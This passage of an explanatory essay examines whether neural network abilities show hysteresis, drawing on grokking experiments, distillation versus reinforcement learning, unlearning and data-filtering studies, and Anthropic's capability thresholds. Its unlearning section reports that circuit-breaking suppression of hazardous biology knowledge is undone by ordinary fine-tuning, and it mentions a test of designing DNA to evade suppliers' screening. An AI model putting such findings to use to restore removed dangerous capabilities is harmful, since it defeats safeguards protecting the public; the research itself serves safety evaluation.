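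Abilities such as writing a working cyberattack probably also depend on many features at once. Each feature could have its own fold, and the ability might disappear when the weakest necessary feature does. The ability would then be easier to remove than a single strong feature, but training that restored the weak feature could bring the ability back.

A two-way sweep of β on a small transformer with a measurable skill would be enough for a first test. Networks trained from scratch at each β would show how much of the skill that setting allows without the sweep's history, and a network held at constant β for the same number of steps would show the effect of extra training. The experimenter should stop lowering β before it reaches zero, because the linear theory predicts permanent loss only while some weight decay remains.

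## Sweep the amount of training data up and down

Training set size is a measure of scale that an experimenter can lower as well as raise, unlike the total number of examples a network has seen. Small networks often train on the same examples many thousands of times, so an experimenter can remove some and continue training. The loss then depends only on the remaining examples, and their number acts as a control parameter.

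*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to a two-way sweep of data. A network that started from random weights reached a test accuracy (accuracy on new questions) of about 0.7 with about 2,000 examples. Networks that had already generalised, and were then trained further on less data, still scored about 0.7 with 800 to 1,000 examples. The gap looks like hysteresis, but it could have other causes.

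### Memorising and generalising circuits

Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between two circuits, or parts of the network that each compute an answer. One circuit memorises the training examples, while the other applies a rule that also works on new ones. Each circuit scores every possible answer, and a higher score for the right answer lowers the loss. Higher scores require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights.

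A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every example it adds, but a circuit that implements the rule needs the same size weights however many examples it covers. At some critical number of examples, the two are equally efficient. Weight decay favours the rule above that number and memorising below it. Grokking occurs above the critical number because networks learn the rule more slowly than they memorise.

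Varma and colleagues tested the claim about weight size by training networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach a given score, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

Whether this competition can produce hysteresis depends on how the cost of a circuit grows with its strength. In the paper's simplified model, a circuit of strength w needs weights of total size Pw^(1/κ), where P is its basic cost and κ is roughly the number of layers whose weights multiply together. If the two circuits use separate weights, the penalty from weight decay is proportional to

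P_g² g^(2/κ) + P_m² m^(2/κ)

where g is the strength of the generalising circuit and m that of the memorising one. Both give the right answers on the training examples, so the training error depends only on g + m. The shape of the penalty decides how the network divides that total.

| κ | Stable states for a given g + m | Effect of changing the amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | One mixture of both circuits | Smooth shift |
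| 2 | The more efficient circuit alone | Jump at the critical number, without hysteresis |
| Above 2 | Either circuit alone | Each state persists, so history matters |

One of the paper's simulations uses κ = 1.2 and a memorising circuit that needs twice the parameter norm of the rule to produce the same output. With these values, the best mixture has g eight times as large as m. With κ = 3, the penalty's exponent is 2/3, the same exponent that trapped the three-layer linear network when weight decay was the control parameter.

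### The two legs of the sweep

The main task was to add two numbers modulo 113, which gives a table of 12,769 sums. The networks were one-layer transformers. Every training step used all the current examples, so an epoch was a single step and there was no sampling noise.

| | New networks | Networks that had already generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Trained on all 12,769 sums |
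| Training examples | 1,500 to 2,050 | 390 to 1,494 |
| Runs | 20 sizes, 10 seeds each | 7 sizes, 10 seeds each |
| Test accuracy of about 0.7 | About 2,000 examples | 800 to 1,000 examples |

At least 6 of the 200 new networks clearly ended up generalising only partially, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

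As the training data was reduced, networks with few enough examples lost the rule but still answered every training question correctly. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. After 100,000 steps on the reduced data, they also found it in many of nine further tasks, including other modular operations and combinations of permutations. For most tasks, changing the strength of weight decay did not affect the amount of data at which ungrokking occurred. Their theory predicts this, because stronger weight decay penalises both circuits without changing which one is more efficient.

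### Testing the gap for hysteresis

The gap is in the direction that hysteresis would produce. Varma and colleagues also compared training losses on the smaller training sets. In every run, the network that had already generalised ended with a lower loss than one that started from random weights. This is good evidence of path dependence, but it does not show whether the networks that started from random weights were in a stable state or just needed more training.

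The upward leg was almost certainly unfinished. The figure of 2,000 comes from one run. Another new network did better with only 1,532 examples, staying at an accuracy of about 0.55 from epoch 8 million to epoch 18 million before rising to 1. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the partly successful networks would have generalised fully with more training.

Training time matters more as the data shrink, because networks take longer to generalize. Power and colleagues found that the median wait grew by 40 to 50% for each 1% of the table removed. At that rate, going from 2,000 examples to 1,000 would make the wait 14 to 24 times as long. The true factor may be larger, since the wait rises faster than exponentially. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that networks trained on 31% or 30% of a modular table still grok but need more epochs than at 33%.

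The two sweeps also do not overlap, since the downward sweep used at most 1,494 training examples and the upward sweep used at least 1,500. Successive sizes in the downward sweep were about 25% apart, so only one, about 955, lies between 800 and 1,000.

Another problem is that the older networks had trained on the whole table, including the sums later used as test questions, so they may have memorized some of the answers instead of computing them. A magnet's past exposure to a strong field involves no such leak of test answers.

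The shape of the return leg also counts against a cusp, which predicts a second jump there. Among networks with weights of similar total size, accuracy changed smoothly with the amount of data, although the fall looks sharp on a wide scale. Some individual networks settled at intermediate accuracies, and the relative strength of the two circuits varied continuously over six orders of magnitude. This fits the model with κ below 2, which has one stable mixture for each amount of data and therefore no hysteresis.

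Varma and colleagues suggest a different reason for the gap. They call a single critical number of examples "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. For modular addition, a network can build the rule from different sets of frequencies, some possibly more efficient than others. A network trained on the full table may have learned a more efficient version that persists when it is then trained on less data, in which case the gap would reflect path dependence without a fold.

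### Rubin's mixed phase

Even when accuracy changes smoothly, there can be jumps inside the network. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) compare grokking to water vapour condensing in a closed container. As the container shrinks, droplets form, but each droplet lowers the pressure on the remaining vapour. Only part of the vapour condenses, so vapour and liquid coexist in a mixed phase over a range of volumes.

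In their theory, the droplets are hidden units of the network, and the state variable is how closely a unit's weights match the pattern to be learned. With little data, every unit's match fluctuates around zero. At a critical point, a second state becomes equally favourable, and some units jump to it. This reduces the network's error, which weakens the pull on the others. As the amount of data increases, more units jump until all have. The average output therefore changes gradually even though each unit jumps.

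For a network learning a cubic function, the transition depends on a single combination of settings:

u = n²s / (σ⁴dN)

Here n is the number of examples, σ² the noise strength, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden units, and s a setting for the size of the output weights. The critical value of u is about 30.2. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs, 700 units and s = 8/700, the formula puts the transition at σ² ≈ 0.18, where Rubin and colleagues found it in ensembles of 200 networks. In the formula, doubling the data has the same effect as halving σ², but the experiment varied only the noise.

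For modular addition, their equations give a mixed phase between σ² ≈ 0.227 and 0.175, over which the error falls by 30%. The calculation treats the training data as covering every possible input, so it leaves out the gap between training and test accuracy that defines grokking. It also describes equilibrium, where the direction of a sweep makes no difference. Because each unit has two states, hysteresis could occur if the network failed to reach equilibrium, but Rubin and colleagues did not run a sweep up and down.

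Their idea suggests a way to examine the intermediate networks in Varma and colleagues' return sweep. If the hidden units fall into two clusters, one that helps compute the rule and one that does not, the network is probably in a mixed phase. A single cluster that shifts gradually would be evidence that the strength of the circuits changes smoothly.

### The dispute over a barrier

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reject the idea of a first-order transition. They studied one-layer transformers trained on half of a table modulo 67. For each combination of training loss and test accuracy, they estimated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that produce that combination. A barrier would appear as a range of intermediate test accuracies with very little volume, which a network would rarely cross by chance.

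They found no such barrier in the two tasks that showed grokking, and no barrier in the training loss either. As the loss fell, the accuracy with the greatest volume changed continuously. They conclude that the memorising state is not even metastable, and compare it to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal. When the training loss is very low, the gradients are tiny, so the network's weights barely change even without a barrier. If they are right, a long delay before grokking is not evidence of two stable states, contrary to Ersoy and Wiesner's account of escape from a trap.

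*How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) argues that an entropy barrier delays generalisation. After the network memorises its examples, it wanders at random among weight settings with zero loss until it reaches the region that generalises. The distance covered by a random walk grows with the square root of time, so if memorising takes 1,000 steps, wandering equally far takes about a million. This matches the original grokking experiment. The model also predicts that the wait falls exponentially as data are added.

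The match depends on both paths being equally long, which Kozyrev does not test. Varma and colleagues saw grokking in networks with no sampling noise, so random wandering cannot be the whole explanation.

Zhang and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Rubin and colleagues to the different networks and training data. The amount of data may matter too. Zhang and colleagues looked at only one training fraction, 50% of the table, while the gap that Varma and colleagues found lies between about 6% and 16%. A barrier could exist in that range even if there is none at 50%.

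The sampling method could also miss a separation between two regions with the same loss and accuracy, because its map has only those two coordinates. Zhang and colleagues also kept the weights within fixed bounds instead of applying weight decay, which the efficiency theory depends on. Their result is strong evidence against a simple barrier in networks with ample training data, but it does not settle what happens near the critical number of examples.

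### Ageing and the runs that would decide

A system that changes slowly can show path dependence even without a second stable state. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers for different lengths of time, then copied each one and gave the copies tiny random disturbances. Copies made at the start of training soon drifted apart, while those made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for much longer. Physicists call this ageing, and it is common in glass. A network trained for longer might likewise respond more slowly when an experimenter removes data, and so keep an ability for longer.

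A fair test would train new and previously trained networks on the same numbers of examples, perhaps 700 to 2,000, and test both on questions excluded from all training. Each run should continue until doubling its length no longer changes the result. Giving both groups the same total number of training steps would help separate the effect of longer training from the effect of having once had more data.

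The most useful addition would be to keep training the networks that have lost the rule while putting the examples back in small steps. If they recover the rule at about the dataset size where they lost it, there is no hysteresis. If they consistently need much more data, even after very long training, the hysteresis is probably real. Chan and colleagues shortened the delay before grokking by randomly swapping about 1% of the parameters within each layer. If a similar disturbance closed the gap between the two dataset sizes, slow movement would be a likely cause, although a large enough disturbance could also carry a network over a ridge.

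Test accuracy alone could miss some effects of training history. In *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), two networks trained by different methods both reached 100% on the same modular task. Each then had to memorise 500 random examples while still training on the original ones. One fell to about 75% on the original test, and the other only to about 95%.

The sweep may also look different outside modular arithmetic. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) found a smoother transition on Yelp reviews, where cutting the training data from 100% to 10% lowered performance by only about 5%. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies. If so, removing data might weaken an ability gradually instead of switching it off.

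### The jump in attention at 300 sequences

The transition is better understood in the copying network that Lavie and colleagues analysed. The network read sequences of 25 symbols from an alphabet of five. A table of 25 by 25 numbers sets how strongly each position attends to every other. Because the task treats all positions alike, they could write this table as a sum of two patterns. In one, each position attends equally to all positions, and in the other, it attends only to the previous symbol. The strengths of the two patterns are the state variables.

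The potential combines a penalty and a reward. The penalty is larger for attention patterns that are less likely before training, so it favours weak patterns. The reward is larger for patterns that predict the training data better, and its weight grows with the number of sequences.

Softmax attention makes each position's attention add up to 1, so stronger copying leaves less for the uniform pattern and a single state variable remains. Softmax also explains the jump. If the previous symbol's score exceeds the others by c, its share of the attention is

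share = eᶜ / (eᶜ + 24)

The first unit of c raises this share from 4% to 10%, while the fourth raises it from 46% to 69%. The penalty grows as c². A small preference for the previous symbol therefore gains little relative to its penalty, while a large one can gain enough to outweigh its penalty. This is why the potential has two minima, which are equally deep at about 300 sequences.

Linear attention has no such constraint, and both strengths can change sign together without affecting the potential. This is the same symmetry as in Landau's magnet without a field. The uniform pattern grows continuously from zero, starting at about 23 sequences in the theory. Copying takes over gradually at around 320, without a second phase transition, because the network has already broken the symmetry.

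Lavie and colleagues trained 10 networks with Adam at each of 14 training-set sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. They then continued with Langevin sampling, which adds noise to the updates so that, given enough time, the network visits each state as often as the theory predicts. The results from both methods closely matched the predictions. In the softmax networks, the two patterns accounted for almost all of the learned attention. But the Langevin runs started from the Adam-trained networks, so they did not separately test where new networks end up.

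Every softmax network trained with Adam reached the better minimum, as the Maxwell rule predicts. Some networks with linear attention, which unlike softmax attention has no first-order transition, became stuck in a worse minimum. Lavie and colleagues left those networks out of their main results.

The softmax results show no sign of hysteresis, but they could not have shown a loop because each network was trained from scratch. An experimenter could train a softmax network on 800 sequences until it copies, then reduce the data to 275, 250 and 200 sequences. If there is hysteresis, the network will keep copying at amounts of data where newly trained networks do not. The experimenter could also use the potential to calculate where the strong-copying minimum disappears, and so predict the position of the second jump before running the test.

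## Go back down: smaller models and removed capabilities

The sweeps of weight decay and training data used small networks. For large language models, the closest thing to a downward sweep is making smaller models from a trained large one, which developers commonly do. If a small model made this way has an ability that other models of its size lack, size alone does not determine whether a model has that ability.

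### Reasoning in small models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, found what looked like a size threshold while working on its reasoning model R1. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. Their answers became longer but repetitive. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially.

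DeepSeek then used the finished model, which has 671 billion parameters, to generate 800,000 training examples for smaller models. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers, scored 9.3%.

The threshold also moved without a teacher model. DeepSeek later applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to a different 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics. The trained model scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for a version its developer had trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek chose a model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model so that its training text could not already contain such reasoning. The earlier failure at 7 billion parameters was therefore not due to a fixed limit on models of that size.

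### Comparisons at equal final size

DeepSeek made a fairer comparison by training two copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-32B. It gave one copy more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and trained the other for two or three passes through the 800,000 examples.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar comparison between two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher model's answers. One copy was trained with reinforcement learning. The other wrote its own answers and was trained to bring its predictions for each token closer to those of a larger Qwen3 model, a method called on-policy distillation.

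Two papers from September 2026 add cases. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* covers a model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* covers a model with 32 billion parameters again, but with easier mathematics tests.

| Final size | Test | Score after reinforcement learning (%) | Score after distillation (%) |
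|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| 32 billion | Average of three easier tests | 93.6 | 91.4 |
| 8 billion | AIME 2024 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| 1.7 billion | AIME 2024, after 150 updates | About 25 | Above 41 |

AIME has 30 questions a year, so DeepSeek's gap of 25.6 points is about eight questions. The other result at 32 billion parameters shows that distillation does not always do better, and that reinforcement learning can achieve more than DeepSeek's 47.0% at this size. The outcome of reinforcement learning also depends on the details of training. A second model trained this way from the same starting point averaged only 85.1%, probably because its practice questions were too easy. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained by reinforcement learning was still improving when the distilled one passed 41%, and it reached 35% after 240 updates.

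In the Qwen3 comparison, distilling from an existing teacher took 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth of the 17,920 that reinforcement learning needed. These figures cover only the training of the small model, not the teacher. DeepSeek spent 147,000 GPU hours on R1, its predecessor R1-Zero and the data for them, and estimated the cost at $294,000, excluding the base model. A developer who already has the large model can make a capable small one with little additional compute.

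The Qwen3 results also suggest that much of the ability was present before either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. With 64 attempts at each question, the starting model solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions at least once. It still solved 27 after reinforcement learning, and 28 after on-policy distillation. On the 2025 questions, the starting model solved 25, compared with 25 after reinforcement learning and 26 after distillation. Both methods mainly made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve occasionally. A developer who tested the starting model with one attempt per question would have put its score at 55% and missed most of what it could solve only occasionally.

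### Extra information from the teacher

None of these comparisons shows that one system has two stable states, because the distilled models learned from different information. In DeepSeek's set-up, each step of reinforcement learning graded 512 answers, so ten thousand steps supplied about 5 million grades, most of them little more than right or wrong. If the 800,000 distillation examples averaged 2,000 tokens, the distilled copy had 1.6 billion tokens of worked answers to imitate. A magnet's state in a weak field can depend on whether it has passed through a strong one, without any such added information.

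In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) show how much the information matters by itself. They had a 235-billion-parameter teacher answer the same questions twice, once with its reasoning written out and once without. They then trained students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other. On open-ended mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 66.3% if it had seen the reasoning and 45.0% if it had not. Both students were the same size and had the same teacher, so learning from a larger model cannot explain the difference.

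Training on reasoning also took more compute for students of the same size, because the answers were 5 to 20 times as long. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning, with a fifth of the compute. When Boizard and colleagues compared students at equal training compute, most of the advantage of reasoning disappeared, although more of it remained on open-ended tasks for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

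The advantage of a teacher may also be temporary. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's loss. They conclude that distillation cannot reach a lower loss than ordinary training if both have enough data or compute. Distillation is more efficient below a certain amount of compute, which grows with the student's size, provided that the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

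In their formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. A small, thoroughly trained teacher and a large, briefly trained one with the same loss would produce equally good students. That is evidence against any lasting memory of the larger size. If the same held for reasoning, each size would have one final level of ability, and a teacher would only help a model reach it sooner. But the formula describes the loss in pretraining on general text. An ability can jump while the loss changes smoothly, and nobody has shown that the formula extends to AIME scores.

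Pruning is closer to a true downward sweep, because the smaller network keeps some of the larger one's weights. Busbridge and colleagues list Nvidia's Minitron among the models for which distillation worked better than ordinary training. Nvidia made the Minitron models by pruning a larger network and then distilling the original into the pruned network, so the benefit could come from the inherited weights, the teacher, or both.

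To separate these two sources, one group of students could start from pruned copies of the large model and another from random weights. Both groups would have the same final architecture, learn from the same text and the same teacher's outputs, and train until more training made no difference. Total compute should also be equal, counting the large model's training towards the pruned group. If, over many seeds, the pruned students kept an ability that none of the others acquired, the inherited state would be the likely cause.

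Even that would show only path dependence. To show hysteresis, the experimenter would have to keep pruning in small steps until the ability disappeared, and find that it disappeared at a smaller size than new networks need to acquire it.

### Forgetting and never having learned

Developers can also try to remove an ability without changing the model's size. They can train the model to forget a subject, which researchers call unlearning, or filter the subject out of the training text from the start. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives the usual standard for successful unlearning, which is that the model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the material. Hysteresis would make this standard hard to meet, because a model that once had the ability could behave differently from one that never did, even under the same conditions.

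In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some models on text from which they had removed the roughly 8 to 9% of documents most likely to concern hazardous biology. They trained another model on all the text, then applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a network's internal response to chosen material. They measured what the models knew with harmless questions about knowledge that tends to accompany hazardous knowledge.

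At first, circuit breaking and filtering seemed about equally good. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions, and filtering gave slightly lower scores when the models had to judge each answer separately. But when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on relevant scientific papers, the filtered ones showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as existing suppression methods could withstand.

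Further training on Wikipedia articles chosen without regard to biology also separated the models. The model with circuit breaking quickly regained its knowledge, while the filtered models stayed as they were. The articles could hardly have taught the first model so much so fast, so the knowledge must have stayed in its weights and the suppression must have worn off. The two kinds of model started with the same size and similar scores and trained on the same text, but ended in different states. This is path dependence, and it matters in practice because companies routinely train open models further on their own documents.

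It is weaker evidence of two stable states. General articles do little to teach a model hazardous biology or make it forget what it knows, so its knowledge can stay the same without being in a stable state, just as a ball on flat ground stays where someone puts it. In the cusp model, a system in a stable state returns there after a small push. To test for this, an experimenter could take one model that knows a harmless subject, such as medicine, and one that does not, and continue training both on text with the same small share of medical articles. There is one stable state if both models eventually settle at the same level of knowledge, and two if they stay apart however long the training lasts.

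Filtering can also leave a model with the general skill needed to apply the knowledge it lacks, a limit that further training does not reveal. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

### The distance back to an ability

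The amount of further training needed to restore an ability measures how far a model is from having it, and this can give a different result from test scores. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show this with medical knowledge, a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters on text from which they had removed the most medical 20%. For some models, they also followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents, which they call suppression during pretraining.

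They then trained each model on medical papers until its loss on them matched an unfiltered model's. The table gives the results for the largest model size. A higher loss on medical questions means that the model appeared to have less medical knowledge before this further training.

| Treatment | Extra loss on medical questions beforehand | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
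| Filtering single tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The unlearned model scored worst on the removed capability, yet it caught up after about a fourteenth of the training that the suppressed model needed. A developer who judged safety by the scores alone would have chosen the wrong model. The gap also widened with model size. Relative to document filtering, suppression during pretraining multiplied the training needed by 3 at 113 million parameters and by 20 at 1.03 billion, while unlearning multiplied it by 1.3 to 1.5 at every size. Suppression was somewhat milder in the largest model, so stronger suppression does not explain the trend.

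Each figure averages three fine-tuning seeds, which do not capture differences between pretraining runs. The distances are also all short. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion used in the largest model's initial training.

This seems to conflict with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood, but the two teams defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi count a model as recovered when it predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does, which it can partly achieve by learning the papers' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts. The subjects and model sizes also differ. Anyone who claims that a removed ability is far from returning therefore needs to say which test would count as its return.

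The order of treatments also matters. In *DETER*, the unlearned model had already been trained on filtered data, so it never had strong medical capabilities to remove. That may be why it resisted retraining slightly longer than the model with filtering alone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports the opposite ranking at 1.8 billion parameters. There, the unlearned model recovered with two-thirds as many tokens as the document-filtered model needed, and one-thirteenth as many as the token-filtered model needed.

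Glarou and Jaggi also varied when the suppression began, starting it at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%, while keeping the number of suppression steps the same. The medical knowledge was harder to restore when suppression started later. However, they also adjusted the strength of the suppression to keep the models' general performance similar. That adjustment could account for some of the effect, which makes the result weaker evidence that the order of training has a lasting effect.

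None of these experiments found a fold. The medical loss began to fall as soon as further training started, steeply in the unlearned model and gradually in the suppressed one. A network trapped behind a ridge would more likely show a long plateau and then a sudden drop, as the linear networks did when they recovered a lost feature.

### Preference tuning with a change of setting

*The Viscosity of Logic*, by the mathematician Marco Pollanen, compares two training paths. This comes closer to a sweep, because one path changes β partway through. Here β is the preference-tuning setting, unrelated to weight decay. The first group of runs tuned Mistral-7B for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The second group trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. It ended with worse logic scores, though its extra training could explain that.

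The measure of logic was the average log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. This margin averaged +0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second, so on average the right answers were more probable in the first group and the wrong ones slightly more probable in the second. A measure of how well the models kept to a required format also fell, from −0.76 to −1.02.

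The logic test had only three items, two about syllogisms and one about ordering. In a separate run at β = 0.01, their margins were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so one item kept the average above zero. A change of 1.23 on a single item could produce the 0.41 difference between the groups. The separate run averaged +0.04, while the group with the same setting and number of steps averaged +0.29, so variation between runs is large compared with the effect.

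There is also a problem with what β means. Preference optimisation of this kind aims for a model in which

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

where the reward expresses how strongly the preference data favour the answer. Suppose one answer's reward is 0.01 higher than another's. Complete training would then multiply its odds by 2.7 at β = 0.01, but only by 1.6 at β = 0.02. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. DeepSeek's formula for reinforcement learning uses β in the same sense, as the weight on a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

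Pollanen instead treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preference data, and concludes that high pressure causes losses that persist when the pressure falls. Pollanen later suggests that the pull towards the original model may dominate at high β, which is the usual reading of β. On that reading, the second group trained first under a stronger pull towards the original model and then under a weaker one, so its low score would not be lasting damage from too much pressure.

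Two hundred steps may be too few for the formula to apply. Early in training, a larger β also increases the gradient, though the optimiser in these runs largely cancels this by rescaling its steps. Recording how far each model had moved from the original would show which description fits. As it stands, the experiment is only weak evidence of hysteresis.

### Persistence within a conversation

A model can also seem to have a memory even when its weights do not change. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) held simulated conversations with three open models and recorded whether each answer contained a certain behaviour, such as a refusal. They estimated the probability that the behaviour continues if the last answer had it, and the probability that it stays absent if the last answer did not. If earlier answers have no influence, these probabilities add up to 1. Across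 six sets of questions, their sum averaged 1.31.

Refusal persisted most strongly. In one set of questionable requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other answer. At those rates, a run of refusals lasts ten turns on average and a run of other answers lasts three. Made-up facts persisted much less, with sums of 1.12 and 1.13. Simhi and colleagues found that behaviours persisted more when they corresponded to more widely separated patterns of activation inside the model.

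This effect differs from everything else in the search for hysteresis because the history is in the conversation's text. The model rereads the whole conversation each time it answers, including its own earlier refusals, and starting a new conversation removes them. The effect also weakened when the questions jumped between unrelated topics. Tests for a removed or reduced ability should therefore start each trial in a new conversation, because an earlier refusal may make the model look less capable than it is.

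Some of the persistence may come from the order of the questions rather than from the model's earlier answers. In the main experiment, Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and a model would often refuse two similar requests even if it could not see the first when answering the second. Comparing each answer with the same model's answer to that question in a fresh conversation would show how much the conversation history contributes to the persistence.

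## What present thresholds measure

Developers define their dangerous-capability thresholds by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known weapon. The main laws cover models based on how much compute is used to train them, and developers then use their own tests to determine which safeguards a model needs. Both kinds of rule rely on assumptions about how one model relates to the next.

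### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) is the basis for two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

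Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report released with the model on 1 September, describes the tests. For CB-1, Anthropic sets a level at which it considers each automated score notable.

| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus, first task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Planning how to obtain a virus, second task | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
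| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | Success for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test, because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory.

For CB-2, Anthropic relies more on human judgement. In one exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert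 would catch.

Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model. It also publishes a risk report on all its models, every three to six months according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has kept Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5, for internal use. During training, the company tests several snapshots (saved copies of the model) and looks at the trend as well as the final result.

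Most people who tested Mythos 5.1 for dangerous biology abilities used an earlier snapshot without safeguards, because the finished model might have refused to answer. Anthropic calls that snapshot representative, which is true only if no relevant ability jumped later in training. In the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, abilities jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Anthropic limits the risk of missing such a jump by running the automated CB-2 tests on the final version.

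Testing a model without safeguards shows what it can do when it doesn't refuse, but not what it could learn from further training on specialised material. Testing it after fine-tuning measures that as well.

### Safety margins

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, included a numerical safety margin. The company was to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better training methods. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed at one level of compute would not become dangerous before six times that level. Because the next test was due at four times that level, a margin of a factor of 1.5 would remain.

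The buffer works only if ability grows predictably. A year later, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. The same update extended the time between tests from three months to six.

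Such a buffer would not protect against a fold. In the cusp model, x rises only a little before the fold and then jumps, so someone who tested the system several times beforehand would see slow improvement and conclude that it was still far from the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a similar limitation in its assessment of misaligned AI, that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

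Tests can also stop registering improvement. If two models both score close to the maximum, their scores won't show a jump in capability between them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the risk report, in which Anthropic is less confident about Model 2 than it was about earlier models in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in capability.

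Anthropic's safety margin now comes mainly from applying safeguards early. It gave Mythos 5.1 expanded biological safeguards even though it had judged the model below CB-2, and it treats recent models as having reached CB-1 without claiming to have proved that they have.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, set conditions for storing a model as well as deploying it. Anthropic could do either if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold. Otherwise, the company first had to put the required safeguards in place and check whether the model needed stronger ones. If it could not control the risk in the meantime, it had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. It also committed to pause the training of equally capable models until its security was good enough.

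Falling back on an older model in this way avoids hysteresis because the stored copy has the same weights Anthropic tested. Training a new, smaller model would not guarantee a return to the earlier state. The old copy can still become more dangerous if people find better prompts or tools for it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The capability thresholds are now part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry, while the company's own duties include publishing safety goals and risk reports. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a response to more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic can still choose to pause when the policy does not require it. A threshold finding therefore still affects safeguards,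 but the company now decides at the time whether to stop development as well.

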